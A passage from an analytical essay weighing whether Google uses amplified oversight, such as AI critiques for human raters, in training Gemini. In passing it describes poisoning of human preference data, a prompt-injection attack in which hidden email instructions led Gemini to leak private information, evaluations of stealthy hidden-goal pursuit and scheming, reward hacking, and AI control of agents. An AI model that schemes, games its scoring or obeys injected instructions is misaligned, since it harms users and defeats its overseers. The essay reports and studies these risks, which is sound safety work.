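Google withholds the sources of human-generated data mainly because the details could help attackers reconstruct, infer or manipulate it. This worry is reasonable, since attackers who knew which contractor supplied preferences about software security could try to get hired there and consistently choose code with a certain flaw.

The argument is weaker for methods. Google could disclose that raters see model-written critiques in some comparisons without naming a contractor or a dataset. An attacker might gain a little from knowing this, for instance by looking for errors the critiques tend to miss. But Google already discloses that a prompted model grades answers against rubrics, which seems at least as useful to an attacker.

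Competition may be a better explanation. In its answers to Stanford CRFM, Google also cites trade secrets as a reason not to disclose how much computing power it used. It withholds what the model cost to build because this could reveal research investments and product plans. Competitors could also copy a better way of collecting feedback. Google would then have the strongest reason to keep quiet about a method that worked well, so its silence is weaker evidence that it doesn't use one.

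### Where Google cites the 2025 approach

The main text of the Gemini 2.5 report cites the 2025 approach by Shah and colleagues once, in the part about tests for severe risks. Google sets alert thresholds well below the capability levels it considers dangerous to create a safety buffer. This only works if AI improves fairly gradually, and Google refers readers to Shah and colleagues for a discussion of that assumption.

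Suppose the dangerous level is 100 points on some scale and the alert threshold is 70. If models gain at most 20 points between tests, a model that scores 69 today can't pass 89 before Google tests again. If a new training method added 40 points between tests, the model could reach 109 without warning.

Like the link in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, this citation has nothing to do with how Google judges Gemini's outputs in training.

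Google tests whether Gemini can pursue a hidden goal without raising suspicion and whether it can reason about its own situation. It used these tests again for Gemini 3 Pro. Five of the nine researchers who published the tests also co-wrote the 2025 approach.

Google cites no research in its two paragraphs on post-training, so the absence of the 2025 approach there is little evidence that Google didn't use it. The absence is stronger evidence in the section on safety training, where Google cites Constitutional AI even though that method only loosely inspired its own recipes. If Google had used the 2025 paper in the same way, we would expect a citation there too.

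The dates weaken this argument. Zhang was already using an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 28 March 2025, a few days before DeepMind announced the 2025 approach. Google is unlikely to have based that version's training on the paper, although many of the paper's ideas were older.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), on its responsible AI work, comes closest to mentioning amplified oversight. In a passage about what its research teams study, Google writes that the 2025 research considers "using AI assistance to help maintain oversight" as one possible mitigation. When Google lists what it does to align its models with its safety policies, it names supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning instead.

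### If Google does not use the methods

If Google doesn't use amplified oversight, we would expect it to describe the methods as research and to describe other uses of AI in its accounts of training. The *Progress Report* fits this well. So does Google's answer about synthetic data in the transparency index, which covers model-written prompts and responses but not critiques for raters. That answer is only weak evidence, because a critique that a rater reads and discards may not count as training data.

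Google does sometimes report when it uses safety research in production. One example is its defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. In Google's tests, an attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions for Gemini to pass on private information. One type of automated attack succeeded about 88% of the time against Gemini 1.5 Pro, but 31% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google attributes the drop to adversarial training it added for Gemini 2.5, and cites a research paper for the details.

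Another example is an AI agent in Chrome that carries out tasks for users. Google says a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, can veto the agent's actions if they don't match what the user wants. Users must also confirm payments and other sensitive actions. Google was willing to publicise this use of an AI judge for oversight after release.

Google describes AI help for human reviewers only in evaluation. In an appendix to the Gemini 2.5 report, it explains how it checked that its tests for severe risks had worked properly. It combined AI and manual reviews of what the agents had done, and used AI assistance to look for obvious cheating, but found none. On one set of machine-learning tasks, it also looked at how the best agent had earned its score, to make sure that the agent hadn't exploited the scoring. Google doesn't explain what the AI showed the reviewers or whether it made their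 judgements more accurate.

These examples make it more likely that Google would also have mentioned AI help for raters, which raises m in the formula, though perhaps not by much. Customers want to know that Gemini will protect their emails and payments, and outside experts want to know that safety tests are sound, but it isn't obvious who would want to know what tools raters use.

The case that Google doesn't use debate is stronger than the case that it doesn't use rater assistance. Shah and Farquhar didn't mention debate when they described their group's production work in July 2026, and they would have had good reason to if it had helped train a Gemini model. They may have had less reason to mention rater assistance, since it could be the work of other teams, such as the one that handled Gemini's safety training in 2024.

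### If Google uses them without reporting it

If Google gave raters AI help without reporting it, its documents would probably still contain traces, such as vague sentences that could cover that help. The Gemini 2.5 report has one about using the model to assist with reward modelling. The foreword to the *Progress Report* has another, which says Google uses automated adversarial testing "so that our world-class human experts provide the critical oversight". This could mean AI finds problems and experts judge them, but the sentence is about testing, and the rest of the document doesn't explain what the experts see.

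Google's low scores in the transparency index fit this explanation and the others equally well. They show that Google withholds much of what it knows about its human data, but it would have received the same zeros whether or not its raters had AI help.

The contractors' silence about an AI assistant is only modest evidence against its widespread use, but if thousands of people had used one every day, someone would probably have mentioned it.

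Small-scale use of AI assistance for raters is easier to reconcile with the evidence. For instance, Google might have a few dozen of its own programmers compare difficult pieces of code with the help of AI critiques, and no contractor would know about it. Their judgements could matter a great deal for code such as a bank's payment software, where most raters would miss a security flaw. Experts might also consult a chatbot on their own initiative, without Google having planned it or checked whether it improves their ratings.

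### If the methods are for later models

The third explanation is compatible with the first, since it gives a reason Google might not use amplified oversight yet. Shah and colleagues wanted measures that a developer could put in place quickly. If Google can add critiques to its rating system in a few weeks, it can wait until it needs them.

Google's tests give some support to the idea that the need was not yet urgent. In Google's threat model, an AI would need a basic understanding of its situation and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm through sabotage. The test results were far from that:

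- Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two of five stealth challenges and two of eleven on situational awareness, as Google reports in its summary of the results.
- Gemini 3 Pro passed one of four on stealth and three of eleven on situational awareness, according to Google.

An outside group also tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model wasn't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed against its users or developers. But the group noted that minor harms such as reward hacking were possible. Better feedback is supposed to reduce reward hacking, which can make a model less useful long before it makes the model dangerous.

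Google's alert thresholds would not show when raters start to need help, because they are based on skills such as hacking and helping to build weapons, not on whether people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.4% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, up from 58.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many raters could not check its answers to such questions without help, yet Google found that the model had not reached any critical capability level.

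Google could set a similar threshold for its raters. It could plant known errors in a sample of answers and measure how many the raters catch. If they caught fewer than, say, 80% in some subject, Google would give them AI help there or send the answers to better-qualified people. This would fit the plan to wait until the methods are needed, because Google would find out when they were needed.

The ease of adding these methods is also an argument against waiting. Putting a critique on a rater's screen takes little engineering, but making sure it improves the rater's judgement takes much longer. Experiments by Jain and colleagues show how easily such help can backfire. If Google waited until its raters were clearly failing, it might have to either use help it had never tested on them or rely on ratings it could no longer trust.

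By October 2026 it was also harder to argue that misalignment was a problem only for later models. In the Argon report, Google devotes about 30 pages to loss of control and states in one heading that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated while people remain involved. One of the five headings in the chapter on mitigations is AI control, which corresponds to the second line of defence in the 2025 approach.

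Google may have good reasons to introduce control first. An agent with access to Google's code could do damage now, so someone has to monitor it, whereas many answers in training may still be easy enough for people or programs to check. The people responsible for Argon's safety probably did not overlook amplified oversight, since Dragan and Popa, who presented the safety work to the public, had helped write the plan that puts amplified oversight first.
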